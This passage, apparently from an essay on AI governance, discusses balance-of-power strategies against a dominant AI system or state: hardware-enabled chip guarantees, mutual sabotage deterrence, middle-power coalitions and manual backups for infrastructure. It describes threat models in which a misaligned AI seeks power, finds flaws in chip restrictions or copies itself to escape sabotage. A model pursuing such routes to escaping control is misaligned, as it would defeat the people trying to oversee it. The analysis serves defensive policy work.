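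Suppose the leading AI system has a strength of 4 and two others have 3 each. The two combine to defeat the leader, and one of them seizes all of the leader's chips intact. That system now has a strength of 7 and its former ally has 3, so it is a stronger would-be hegemon than the one they defeated. If the allies destroyed the leader's chips instead, they would remain equal.

This applies to people who use AI as well as to misaligned systems. A government or company that took emergency control of the world's computing power to defeat a dangerous system might not give it back. Britain was a safer rescuer because its army was small. The equivalent would be a force that could shut down or destroy data centres but could not easily run them for itself.

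Carlsmith also considered whether people might share power with misaligned systems they could not defeat. He thought the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubted the arrangement would last, because systems with long-term aims would still have reason to increase their power.

### Keeping a reserve on purpose

Several recent proposals try to preserve independent strength before a crisis. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed attaching a tamper-resistant processor to advanced AI chips, which could prove to other countries what the chips were doing or stop them from breaking agreed rules. They listed seven ways, some of which need no special chips, to keep one state from getting too far ahead:

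| Guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of models or the data and computing used to train them | Better algorithms would still improve capabilities |
| Limit total data-centre computing power | States with better algorithms could still get ahead |
| Limit measured capabilities | The tests would have to withstand deliberate cheating |
| Share access to the leading models | Chips could hardly enforce this without a trusted third party |
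| Let each bloc veto the others' AI activity | A veto on particular projects is harder to build than a general off-switch |
| Put all frontier development in one international project | Governments would have to give up a great deal |
| Limit the size of armed forces | AI might bring a military advantage without new weapons |

Judged by the five conditions, mutual vetoes look the most useful, because they give weaker states a way to act quickly without letting them take over the leader's systems. Aarne and Petrie expected states to use a veto mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A single international project would run contrary to Dehio's argument. It could prevent a race between states, but if its AI system turned out misaligned, no comparable system would exist outside the project.

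The chips could also fail. Aarne and Petrie suggested thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If *n* devices were compromised, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices but only about 10 per cent for 100. Stealing a powerful model might require just one compromised device. They also warned that a state which secretly found a flaw in the system might remove the restrictions on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. A misaligned AI system would have the same reason to look for such a flaw.

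Leading states would probably prefer to promise less. Aarne and Petrie described a "sovereignty guarantee", under which a state could keep its lead but would not develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. They thought weaker states might insist on a balance of power early, while those states still had economic and military leverage. Once an unforeseen weapon appeared, it might be too late to bargain. Davidson's argument about growth also supports bargaining early.

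*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of special chips. It describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This resembles the early coalition that European states often failed to form. But governments would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time, and they might mistake an ordinary project for one and start a war. Sabotage would also do little against a misaligned system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

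Countries without leading AI companies could try to act together. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that such countries agree to oppose the development of AI far more capable than people, using trade restrictions and other pressure on states that continued. Some have leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But cutting off new machines would not disable the chips a leader already had, so this pressure works best early. Middle powers would also face the old temptation to leave the effort to others, or to accept a private deal with the leader.

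Other proposals would spread power within countries. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes checks and balances among all four. The plan assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. Legal checks would restrain a misaligned system only while people could still enforce them.

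Enforcement would be easier if people could still operate essential services without AI. Governments could keep manual controls for some power grids, communications and military units, and train people to use them. This would cost money every year and might seem wasteful, since the automated versions would usually work better. It would also have to start before the last engineers who knew the manual systems retired.
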